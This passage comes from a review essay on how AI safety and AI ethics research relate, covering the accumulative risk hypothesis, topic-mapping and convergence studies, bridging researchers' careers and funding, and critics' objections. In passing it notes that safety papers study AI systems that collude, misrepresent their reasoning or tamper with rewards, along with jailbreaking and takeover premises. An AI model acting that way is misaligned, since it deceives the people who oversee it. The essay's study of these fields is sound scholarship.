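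Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of the disrupted systems recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that its damage would be permanent. The step from severe collapse to unrecoverable collapse is the weakest in the argument. Kasirzadeh also offers a more modest version that doesn't need this step, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that humanity survives.

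A second difficulty with the scenario is that the hypothesis is meant to explain how a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario illustrates the hypothesis only if a society with trusted institutions would recover from the same attack. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one, but does not estimate the probability of either and calls for simulations to study how the harms would interact.

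This is the clearest synthesis among these works because it treats harms that ethics researchers study as causes of the outcome that safety researchers most want to prevent. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she suggests many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

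However, the synthesis covers only some of what ethics researchers care about. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social harms have existential implications. A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants is unjust even if it never weakens civilisation, and in that case the accumulative hypothesis gives safety researchers no additional reason to fix it.

### What both literatures study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for overlap between safety and ethics by mapping the topics of 3,550 papers, slightly more than they scored for bridging. The 1,770 ethics papers came from every year of the AIES (833) and FAccT (937) conferences. Of the 1,780 safety papers, 383 came from an earlier review and 1,397 from the publications of laboratories and individual researchers. They stopped collecting papers on July 9, 2025.

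They began with software that groups papers by wording. Guided by the results, they drew up detailed categories by hand over three rounds. Ethics had 60 kinds of risk and 79 kinds of remedy, while safety had 56 kinds of risk and 70 kinds of remedy. One team member then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and gave each paper up to three categories.

The annotator did this twice. In the first pass, ethics papers could receive only ethics categories and safety papers only safety categories, which showed what each field mostly studies. In the second, any paper could receive any category. An ethics paper on impersonation that received the safety category "jailbreaking", for instance, would count as overlap.

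They highlight several problems that appear in both literatures. The table shows how each field approaches six of them.

| Shared problem | In ethics papers | In safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining decisions to the people they affect, so that someone can be held to account | Understanding, monitoring and controlling a model, so that it doesn't fail |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness and equitable outcomes | Whether tests capture capabilities, robustness and misalignment |
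| Governance | Who is liable when a system causes harm | How to keep a system reliable throughout its life |
| Value learning | How to find out what different people value | How to infer human goals from behaviour or feedback and train a system to follow them |
| Changing data | Whether a fair system stays fair in new conditions | Whether a system still performs well in new conditions |
| Misuse | Impersonation, unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking, tampering and other attacks |

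Some of these overlaps are weaker than they seem. Safety and ethics researchers both use the term "interpretability", but a diagram of the circuits inside a neural network wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what would change the bank's decision. The fields do share some tools, such as autoencoders, which are networks that compress information and then reconstruct it. Researchers in both fields use them to study what a model has learned, though ethics researchers look for bias and safety researchers look for concepts they can understand.

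Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider value learning perhaps the most striking overlap between AI safety and AI ethics. A company that trains a model on human feedback has to decide whose feedback to use and what to do when people disagree. Ethics researchers have methods for finding out what different groups value, and safety researchers have methods for training a system on the answers. Building a system that reflects many people's values would require something like both kinds of work.

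Other problems appeared almost entirely in one literature. Only ethics papers contained much work on algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, the unequal effects of environmental damage, or people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers contained nearly all the work on AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or misrepresent their reasoning, and on outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found differences in methods, with little safety work on reducing bias and no ethics work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

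The coding gives a reasonable overview, but its details depend on how one of the two people who designed the categories read the abstracts. For example, accumulative risk was one of the most frequent categories in a large group of safety risks. Kasirzadeh had proposed the accumulative risk hypothesis and helped write the list of categories, so another team might have categorized the same papers differently.

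Working on overlapping topics is also very different from working together, and very few of the papers counted as critical bridging. Two researchers can both write about faulty benchmarks for years without reading each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map mainly helps such researchers discover each other, so most of its value is at Burt's first level, though it also points to practices worth transferring.

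### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures were converging. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings received similar lists. They compared the embeddings using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here, a and b are the embeddings of two papers. The top of the fraction multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings, treated as arrows. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.

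For each year, they averaged the similarity between every safety paper and every ethics paper, and this average rose over time. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average of all the ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average of all the safety papers. Safety papers had moved towards ethics more than ethics papers had moved towards safety.

They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent rise by making scientific prose more uniform. If many authors polish their abstracts with similar chatbots, the embeddings could grow more alike even if the research stays as far apart. Researchers could check how much of the rise came before such tools were common, or compare both literatures with an unrelated field, since writing tools should make that field's abstracts more similar too.

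Another, simpler explanation is that both communities now study large language models, so their abstracts share more vocabulary than they did when one wrote about game-playing agents and the other about court decisions. Studying the same models could make collaboration easier, but it doesn't mean the researchers agree about what is wrong with them.

### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers deal with tensions between the communities:

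- *Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other side. Criticism can expose hidden assumptions, but in this form it often turns into personal attacks and puts off newcomers.
- *Disengagement* means avoiding the dispute, for example by insisting on sticking to technical work. It keeps the peace, but leaves crude stereotypes of both communities in place.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence* means sharing a conference or a project while dividing up the work, so that one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Nobody checks how the parts affect each other.
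- *Critical bridging* means stating the disagreements openly and looking for work that people can still do together, such as debates between opponents or jointly designed evaluations.

Work that covers both communities' concerns separately is easy to mistake for synthesis. In a report with one chapter on bias and another on loss of control, for example, each chapter could be read alone without losing anything. A useful test is whether removing either part would force a change in the other. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis passes because the catastrophe it describes could not happen without the social harms. The list of harms by Weidinger and colleagues fails, although their three layers do better.

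Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and within it they chose to connect problems rather than communities or worldviews, largely for practical reasons. They could find shared problems by reading papers, but learning how to connect communities would take sociologists and anthropologists who study the people in them. Connecting worldviews would mean dealing with disagreements about political philosophy and about moral positions such as longtermism, which they did not expect their data to resolve.

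They accept that by concentrating on what researchers can share, they may underestimate how useful confrontation is when a compromise would only make a company look responsible. They also have no procedure for cases where the two communities want incompatible things. In their collection, for example, ethics papers on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, tend to focus on accountability, while safety papers tend to focus on misuse. If one researcher wants a model released so that outsiders can inspect it, and another wants it withheld so that criminals can't alter it, having a problem in common doesn't settle whether to release the model.

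## Where have bridging researchers built their careers, and with what influence?

Seth Lazar, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Iason Gabriel, Laura Weidinger, William Isaac and Alondra Nelson are among the better-known researchers who work across AI safety and AI ethics. Five of the six have worked at Google DeepMind or visited it as researchers. Their careers show that someone can do well working in both fields, but it is much harder to tell whether working in both helped them, or what happened to less visible people who tried the same thing.

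Each of the six has either published on problems from both communities or spent several years on public work that joins them. Sitting on a committee with members of both communities or contributing to one large joint report is not enough, because Ines, the statistician, could then qualify by checking other people's numbers. Nelson meets the rule least clearly, because her best-known contribution to safety research is a short article she wrote with Lazar, but she is the only one of the six who has held a senior government post.

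### Routes into both fields

Lazar came to AI from the philosophy of war. According to the CV on the website of his research group, the MINT Lab, he studied English literature at Oxford, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in political theory there. He wrote his thesis on war and the special duties people owe to those close to them, and later published a book about sparing civilians. By 2017 he was an associate professor at the Australian National University and head of its school of philosophy.

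In 2019 Lazar became the founding lead of Humanising Machine Intelligence, a large project at the university on the morality, law and politics of data and AI. He became a full professor in 2020, co-chaired AIES in 2021 and FAccT in 2022, and ran his first workshop with "AI safety" in its title in 2023. He therefore came to safety through ethics, and only after he had a senior job. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy in Washington, and his faculty page, *Seth Lazar*, lists his group's subjects as AI safety, governance and resilience.

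Kasirzadeh began combining the fields much earlier in her career. She has one doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology and another in mathematics. Before she joined the University of Edinburgh in January 2022, she was a visiting researcher at DeepMind and a postdoctoral fellow on Humanising Machine Intelligence, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Profile*. She was a programme co-chair of FAccT in 2023. She has also been visiting faculty at Google Research, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*.

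She then moved to Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor in both its philosophy department and its department for software and society. Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her concurrent roles as part-time researcher at DeepMind, member of FAccT's steering committee, and programme co-chair of the 2025 and 2026 conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). GovAI's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her as an affiliate of that centre, which studies the governance of advanced AI. Probably few people have had formal ties to so many institutions across both AI safety and AI ethics.

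Gabriel, like Lazar, has an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy. Before he joined DeepMind, he taught philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to MINT Lab's *Iason Gabriel*. He is a staff research scientist on DeepMind's ethics research team, where he studies distributive justice, human rights and how to align AI with human values.

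On her page *Laura Weidinger*, Weidinger describes herself as an expert on AI safety evaluation who takes "a sociotechnical approach that focuses on risks to people". Her *Selected Research* page lists contributions to several DeepMind models, including Gopher, Sparrow and Gemini, so she has worked on building systems as well as evaluating them. Another page, *Evaluating AI systems for Ethics & Safety*, invites collaborators to help build the field of sociotechnical evaluation.

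Isaac has had ties to organisations with quite different concerns. The Simons Foundation's *William Isaac, Ph.D* describes him as a staff research scientist at DeepMind, an adviser to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and a research affiliate of GovAI. The profile evidently dates from when GovAI was part of Oxford University. He earlier held a fellowship from the Open Society Foundations, which fund work on human rights and democracy.

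Nelson, a sociologist, led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for much of 2022. That October, the office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles on discrimination, privacy and other harms from automated systems. Her article with Lazar appeared in 2023, so she too was already prominent when she wrote about AI safety.

These six careers are connected, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Kasirzadeh worked on the project that Lazar founded, and Gabriel is a senior research affiliate of Lazar's lab. Gabriel and Lazar also contributed to a 2026 paper on alignment. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 FAccT paper, has 23 authors, including Kasirzadeh, Gabriel, Weidinger and Isaac. If one of them did well because of a generous employer or helpful contacts, some of the others probably benefited from the same thing.

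### Employers and funders

DeepMind may attract bridging researchers because it has had jobs that suit them. In *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values, DeepMind*, the company advertised for someone to study philosophical questions about artificial general intelligence, including questions of ethics and alignment. The person would choose research questions, work with other teams and conduct experiments. A committee filling that post has little reason to ask whether a candidate belongs to safety or to ethics, whereas not clearly belonging to either could count against the same person in an ordinary university department.

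However, people in such jobs depend on the company continuing to want the work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Google decided to move a team of 90 people out of DeepMind. The team covered concerns from both communities, as its duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared that the move would harm their work. Such a reorganisation can break up one of the few places where the two kinds of research share an employer, even if the company's reasons have nothing to do with the divide between them.

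Universities offer more independence, but a researcher with appointments in two departments may have to satisfy both, like Krackhardt's broker. Someone who already has tenure, as Lazar did, can take that risk more easily than an assistant professor.

Lazar's CV also lists in unusual detail who has funded his work. The table lists some of the largest grants and those most relevant to AI safety.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
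|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Australian Research Council | A$366,000 | The justification of war |
| 2016 | Australian Research Council | A$335,000 | Ethics and risk, with five colleagues |
| 2019 | Australian National University | A$5.5 million | Humanising Machine Intelligence, with nine colleagues |
| 2021 | Australian Research Council | A$1,020,698 | Power, its justification and AI |
| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US$500,000 | A toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety |
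| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | US$480,000 | Sociotechnical AI safety at the MINT Lab |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$999,886 | The effects of AI agents on society |
| 2024 | OpenAI | US$50,000 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents |

The two grants for sociotechnical AI safety come to almost US$1 million. Survival and Flourishing has long supported work on existential risk, so at least one funder close to the safety community has funded a former FAccT chair for research that joins the two fields. Kasirzadeh's fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is another example. Schmidt Sciences sorts its fellows by "hard problem" and places her project under alignment, although it draws on philosophy and systems theory rather than taking a mainly technical approach.

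Lazar was already good at winning grants before this work. His CV lists only successful applications, so we can't calculate his success rate or tell whether proposals confined to one field would have raised more. Bromham and colleagues could show that interdisciplinary proposals did worse at the Australian Research Council because they also had data on unsuccessful proposals.

### Which brokerage roles do they play?

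One person can fill several of Gould and Fernandez's roles. The classifications below place Lazar and Gabriel in the ethics community and Weidinger in the safety community, a judgement based on their conference posts, teams and self-descriptions.

| Researcher | Exchange | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar | Gave a 2024 lecture on catastrophic AI risk at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness | Gatekeeper, who brings a safety question into ethics |
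| Lazar | Argued in *Science* that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate | Representative, who takes an ethics argument to safety |
| Gabriel | Brings ideas about justice and disagreement over values to alignment research | Representative |
| Weidinger | Uses methods for studying people and institutions to evaluate the safety of models | Gatekeeper, who brings those methods into safety |
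| Nelson | Helps to connect both communities with public policy | Liaison, from outside both |

Kasirzadeh does not fit easily into the scheme, which has no role for someone who, as she seems to be, is a full member of both communities. She looks like a representative of ethics when she argues that ordinary social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, and she could act as a gatekeeper for safety research when she helps to choose FAccT's programme. Isaac's affiliations show whom he may have been able to connect, but not what those people exchanged.

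Some other classifications are also debatable. For example, Lazar and Gabriel become liaisons if philosophy counts as a third community. Anyone comparing the careers of gatekeepers and liaisons would have to settle such questions first, preferably without knowing how successful each person had become.

### The authors of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gave members of both communities formal roles in the same document. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about catastrophic risks, chaired the first full edition, published in January 2025. The 96 experts involved included a writing group, senior advisers, and panel members nominated by governments and international organisations.

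The writing group included Stephen Casper, who studies attacks on AI models and ways to audit them, and Rishi Bommasani, who has worked on transparency among AI developers. It also included Deborah Raji, known for her audits of face-analysis systems, and Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor of ethics and computational technologies. Heidari co-founded and, until 2025, co-led the university's Responsible AI Initiative, according to West Virginia University's *Hoda Heidari*. Nelson was a senior adviser. Lazar has written with Nelson, Bommasani and Heidari, so some of the ties between people in this large group already existed.

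The report's contents were similarly mixed. A chapter on malfunctions covered unreliable systems, biased systems and loss of human control over AI, while another part covered harms to society, such as damage to privacy and the labour market. Putting bias and loss of control in one chapter made it easier for readers to see both as safety problems, but it did not require the people writing about one to work with those writing about the other.

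An author list of this kind could badly distort a study of co-authorship. If all 96 contributors counted as authors, the report alone would create 96 × 95 / 2, or 4,560, links between pairs of people. Many of these people would have worked on different sections or only commented on drafts. Roytburg and Miller avoided this problem because they studied conference papers, but their network would miss any real collaboration that the report produced.

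The second edition appeared in February 2026. One of its two lead writers was Carina Prunkl, whose 2020 paper with Jess Whittlestone criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term". A lead writer has much more say over a report's structure than one adviser among many, so Prunkl's appointment is better evidence of a bridging researcher's influence than most of the names on either list, though her other expertise could explain why she was chosen.

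Influence over the report is also different from influence over governments. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, so a bridging researcher might have changed how the report treated a risk without changing what any American official did about it.

### Kinds of influence

Citation counts are the easiest measure to collect, but they are a poor measure of these researchers' influence. The 2022 risk taxonomy adds all its citations to each contributor's total, whether that person designed the taxonomy or contributed a paragraph. A large share of the 72 articles, preprints and reports on Lazar's CV concern war, self-defence or moral theory, so his total would partly measure his standing among philosophers who have no interest in AI. A better count would include only papers that join safety and ethics, and would separate citations from the two communities, because a paper that 200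 ethics researchers and no safety researchers cite has had little influence across the divide.

Employers differ in what they let researchers influence. Lazar can build a research group and choose its questions. Weidinger's contributions to DeepMind models put her closer to decisions about systems that many people use. A professor may be freer to criticise those decisions in public.

Grants can affect other people's careers as well as the holder's. Lazar used a 2023 field-building grant of US$50,000 to develop what he calls the normative philosophy of computing, and has organised workshops on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford, in Rio de Janeiro and on the Australian coast. These workshops might matter more than a much larger research grant if they led people from different communities to work together. A study could test this by checking whether pairs of participants were more likely to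 write a first joint paper afterwards than similar pairs who did not attend.

Official appointments range from largely honorary posts to ones with real power. Kasirzadeh's role on the World Economic Forum's council on artificial general intelligence lets her advise. As a programme co-chair, she has helped organise how a conference selects papers, and so helped decide what its community will read. In terms of Kwon and colleagues' distinction between access and control, a programme chair has both early access to what crosses between the communities and some control over it.

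Influence on what other people study or build is the hardest kind to show. In April 2024 Gabriel and his co-authors published a 274-page paper on the ethics of AI agents, systems that take actions for their users. They recommended that companies avoid making agents too human-like and that agents always disclose that they are AI. They also advised companies to decide which actions an agent may take automatically, which need a person's confirmation and which to prohibit. TIME's *Iason Gabriel* (2024) reported that Gabriel expected the work to influence how Google designed its systems and the rules that govern them.

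TIME was more cautious. It pointed out that Google now makes most of its money from advertising, although its founders warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. The recommendations about agents are specific enough to check against Google's products, for example by examining whether its agents disclose what they are and which actions they take without asking. Even if the products matched the paper, Google might have made the same choices because of regulators, competitors or other employees.

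These forms of influence need not go together. A critic with no official position can change how a whole community designs its tests, and a researcher can have a secure post at a company that ignores their advice. Similarly, the company Burt studied rewarded many of its managers for being brokers but seldom carried out their ideas.

### Why successful careers are weak evidence

Anyone who picks bridging researchers from fellowship lists, faculty pages and magazine profiles will mostly find successful ones. Suppose 100 people who bridge safety and ethics and 100 equally able specialists enter AI research. Ten years later, 20 of the bridging researchers and 40 of the specialists are still publishing, including ten professors in each group. Both groups had the same 10% chance of becoming professors, and bridging researchers were more likely to stop publishing. But among those still publishing,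 half of the bridging researchers are professors, compared with a quarter of the specialists, so bridging seems to double a person's chances.

These numbers are invented, but Berkes and colleagues did find early departures among the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers. If something similar happens in AI, profiles of people who are still prominent would not show it.

Success may also come before bridging. Lazar was head of a school before he turned to AI, and Nelson had run a White House office before the *Science* article. Senior people risk less by crossing into another field, and others are more likely to invite them. Kasirzadeh is an exception because she had ties to DeepMind and published at FAccT before she became a professor. Her two doctorates may have helped her with both communities, but they would probably have helped her in a single field too.

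Roytburg and Miller counted 3,792 mixed authors, of whom 2,328 (61%) had written at least two of the papers in the collection, compared with 13% of the pure safety authors and 14% of the pure ethics authors. At least part of this difference arises because publishing more makes an author more likely to count as "mixed", so we cannot conclude that people who bridge are more than four times as likely to keep publishing.

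Their author network also leaves out the other 1,464 mixed authors, who had written only one paper in the collection. Some had only started in 2025. Others may have moved to a different topic, taken a job where they seldom publish, or given up research. If trying to bridge the two communities damages careers, many of the people it damaged are probably among these single-paper authors.

A fairer study would classify people only by their first paper. For example, it could take everyone whose first paper in 2020, 2021 or 2022 combined safety and ethics, and match each of them with someone whose first paper was only about safety or only about ethics. The two should have started in the same year, at similar conferences and career stages, and with teams of similar size. Researchers could then see who was still publishing four years later, who had found a permanent job or a grant, and whose work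 the other community cited.

The collection of safety and ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released would be a good place to find bridging researchers. Researchers could read the papers that seem to join the two fields and keep those that do more than share keywords. Their authors would probably include students and little-known researchers as well as people profiled in *TIME*. Kasirzadeh is a prominent bridging researcher herself, so a team other than theirs should choose the papers before anyone uses them to judge how well bridging researchers have done.

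Matching would not remove every difference. Students who choose to bridge may be more confident or have more supportive supervisors, and either could help their careers. It would help to find an event that pushed some people towards bridging for reasons unrelated to their ability. A fellowship that chose at random among equally good applicants and placed some of them with a mentor from the other community would be close to an experiment.

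### People who stop

First-person accounts from people who tried to bridge the communities and stopped could reveal what publication records cannot, such as whether a supervisor had warned them or they had become more interested in something else. Accounts of leaving an employer are a poor substitute. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the company from making an AI deal with the Pentagon and seeking support from prominent researchers at an IASEAI conference. Turner has worked on alignment, and the dispute was over military use and corporate promises, which also concern ethics researchers. But the essay is about a break with a company, not about being penalised by one research community for working with another.

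People often stop bridging without leaving a job. A doctoral student who has written one fairness paper and one alignment paper might write the next three only about alignment, send them to different conferences and never mention the change. To an outsider this would look like an ordinary choice of specialism, and it might be one. To find out, interviewers would need to identify such people from their early papers and ask what they had hoped to do next, who had advised them, and whether they had applied for jobs or grants that would have let them keep working in both fields.

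## What do critics on each side say about bridging work?

Few critics attack bridging researchers by name. Ethics critics mostly object to the safety community, its donors and the companies that employ its members. Safety critics mostly object to treating bias and extinction as one field. These complaints count against bridging only if another premise is added, such as that collaborating with people helps them whatever the project is about, and that premise is often the weakest part of the argument.

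### The legitimacy objection

Some ethics critics think joint work lends legitimacy to people who don't deserve it. This counts against bridging only if those people are doing harm, cooperation makes them look more responsible than they are, and the damage outweighs any good the joint work does.

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) argues that effective altruism drives the AI research agenda and has created a race to spread harmful systems. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) connect the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with seven movements that they abbreviate as TESCREAL, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the values behind that pursuit to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and argue that AGI's proponents use the language of safety "to evade accountability".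 They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than AGI.

Torres considers even safety researchers who want to slow AI down to be poor allies. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reports in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Torres expects these researchers, once they think they have solved alignment, to join the race to superintelligence, which Torres regards as an inherently Western and colonial project.

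Häggström concedes that some facts fit this picture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about AI risk in 2023 and kept racing to develop AI. Until about 2022, many safety researchers avoided proposing a slowdown for fear of looking like Luddites. But he thinks ethics and safety researchers have a more obvious common opponent in accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with as few restrictions as possible. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly by cutting the end of a sentence in which Hinton said that people urgently need to confront bias and discrimination.

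The history of a movement's ideas is weak evidence of what a particular researcher wants now. Torres's prediction is more useful because an ethics researcher can test it by asking a prospective partner whether they would want someone to build superintelligence if alignment worked. Some would say yes but might still agree with the ethics researcher that a hospital's chatbot needs better testing.

Whether cooperation creates undeserved trust depends on who controls the results. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. An outside ethics researcher who co-wrote such a paper could lend credibility to findings that the company had filtered. This objection is much weaker for two academics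 who test a company's model without its permission and publish whatever they find.

### Taking the language and leaving the demands

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but warn of co-optation, in which people use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities.

*AI Safety* (2024) applies this worry to the word "safe". If the definition of safety ignores structural harm, a company could call a racist predictive policing system safe, or software that keeps gig workers' wages low. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, adds that an organisation's vocabulary helps to determine what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. It argues that OpenAI's executives presented safety as preventing catastrophe, which deflected attention from harms such as lost jobs.

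Suppose delivery drivers want a say in how an app sets their pay. A joint team of safety and ethics researchers responds by measuring how often the algorithm underpays them by mistake. The company could correct every mistake and still refuse to give the drivers a say.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies will misuse the word "safety", but they blame its narrow definition. If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition, which covers all harm from AI, nobody could call a discriminatory policing system safe just because it doesn't threaten extinction.

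This is a good reply to *AI Safety*, but it doesn't help the drivers much. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. They leave much of that work outside AI safety, along with work whose main aim is justice for people AI has harmed. In one way this protects ethics researchers, who can keep asking who should hold power without having to call it safety research.

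However, they also recommend that AI companies merge their ethics and safety teams. A merged team with the job of reducing harm would have little reason to employ someone who asks whether the company should set drivers' pay at all. The drivers' demand could disappear even if everyone on the team meant well.

Silva and Oduro's counts suggest that safety research has so far taken up little of what ethics researchers study. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it central. These figures are better evidence of neglect than of co-optation, since a paper that never mentions race can't be borrowing the language of racial justice. Likewise, only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in terms of safety.

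### Conflicts over power

Ethics critics can also argue that bridging hides conflicts over power. Some disputes are about who gets to decide, and finding a shared technical problem won't resolve them. A researcher who looks for shared problems will tend to pass over these disputes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map shows that both fields study benchmarks, but not who pays for the benchmarks or who benefits from the results. They come close to conceding this limitation when they write that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests, which they did not study, may be the main causes of open hostility.

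Other bridging researchers give priority to the issue of power. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the field's prevailing technical agenda "inadequate". An article like this makes the conflict more visible, though it may reduce goodwill somewhat.

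The communities may also agree about power more often than critics expect. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2019 bridging paper with Stephen Cave, suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum (as Sean_o_h) that both sides could work for outside oversight of large technology companies. As an example, he cited a statement by the AI Now Institute, an ethics organisation, against exempting general-purpose AI from the European Union's AI Act. He thought the statement could almost as easily have come from an organisation like GovAI.

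*We are fighting a shared battle*, a forum post from March 2023, argues that people need to take broadly the same actions whether or not they worry about extinction, so they should campaign together despite disagreeing about the harms. This seems right about outside oversight but less convincing about whether companies should release their models' weights, because the two communities may want opposite rules there.

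### The dilution objection

On the safety side, the main objection is that a wider definition of safety would dilute work on catastrophe. Catastrophe would be far worse than most other harms, and a field that covers everything may give it too little of the limited money, attention and space in legislation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the safety community has long worried that taking up the public's ordinary concerns would have this effect. The article disagrees, arguing that fears about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance are connected to safety researchers' own fears that people will gradually lose power to AI.

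The dilution objection and the ethics side's complaint that safety is a distraction both rest on the assumption that the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström points out that interest in one field can instead raise interest in the whole subject, which may benefit the other field too. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after existential risk became a major news story that spring, though other changes at the time could explain the gain. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first encountered safety concerns were more supportive of tackling ethical problems. Neither result shows whether attention to ethics helps or harms safety, so neither settles the dilution objection.

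Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the objection by comparing two scenarios. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", the community ranks projects only by how much they should reduce catastrophic harm from future systems. In the "Safe Scenario", it ranks every project by how much it should reduce harm from AI, so work on catastrophe loses its automatic priority but may still come first on merit. They suspect it would not, and argue that if so, favouring it was making people less safe.

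The logic is sound if people rank the options accurately, since the best choice from a long list can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. The dilution objection is largely a doubt that they would rank them accurately.

Suppose one project would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, preventing 1,000 deaths in expectation. Another project costs the same and would prevent 200 deaths from faulty medical software. A perfect committee would fund the first. A cautious committee, unable to check the one-in-a-million figure, might assume one in ten million. The first project would appear to prevent only 100 deaths, so the committee would fund the second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that technical work is much easier to assess when the systems already exist, which is a reason to expect this kind of error.

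A narrow field makes errors of its own. People who joined because they fear catastrophe may overestimate its probability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe two papers that report similar experiments. Only one presents its results as a contribution to the safety of future systems, and a community focused on catastrophe would favour it even though its experiments are no better. The choice is therefore between two imperfect committees, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't establish which would make the worse mistakes.

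Ranking projects on merit also requires a common measure of harm. The two communities disagree about questions such as whether human extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths or much worse because nobody is born afterwards, and how a committee should weigh a death against thousands of unjust loan refusals. Redefining the field doesn't resolve these disagreements.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply therefore shows that a wider definition need not make catastrophe a lower priority. It won't reassure a safety researcher who distrusts the committee, especially since Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves expect work on catastrophe to lose out. A funder could adopt their definition and still reserve part of its budget for catastrophic risk. Their best evidence against dilution is that some research needn't compete. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because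 both appeared in their training text, so one method might reduce both.

### Do bridging researchers reject what safety needs?

Safety researchers may also doubt that they can cooperate with people who reject the assumptions behind their work. The first three premises in the table come from Häggström's outline of the case for existential risk. Critics often attribute the fourth to the safety community.

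| Premise | What someone who rejects it could still work on with safety researchers |
|---|---|
| AI could far exceed people in the abilities needed to take over the world. | Attacks on models, interpretability and misuse |
| This could happen fairly soon. | The same problems, and slower work on institutions |
| Without great care, such an AI may have goals that conflict with human welfare. | Limits on what governments and companies do with powerful AI |
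| Technical work on models can solve most of the problem. | Oversight, auditing and the study of how people use AI |

Lazar and Nelson reject the fourth premise, but this doesn't set them apart from safety researchers. Häggström reports a growing feeling in large parts of the safety community that solving alignment is no longer enough and that developers may also have to slow down.

It is also unclear how many bridging researchers reject the other three premises. Kroll and colleagues dismiss existential risk but weren't trying to connect the safety and ethics communities, while Kasirzadeh takes the risk seriously. Nobody seems to have surveyed bridging researchers on these premises, so the claim that many reject them rests on a few prominent examples.

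Much joint research doesn't depend on the premises. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that questions about robustness or interpretability are much the same whatever risk a researcher has in mind. The premises matter more when people must decide what to fund first or whether to halt the training of a powerful model. Two researchers could write several papers together and still disagree about such a decision.

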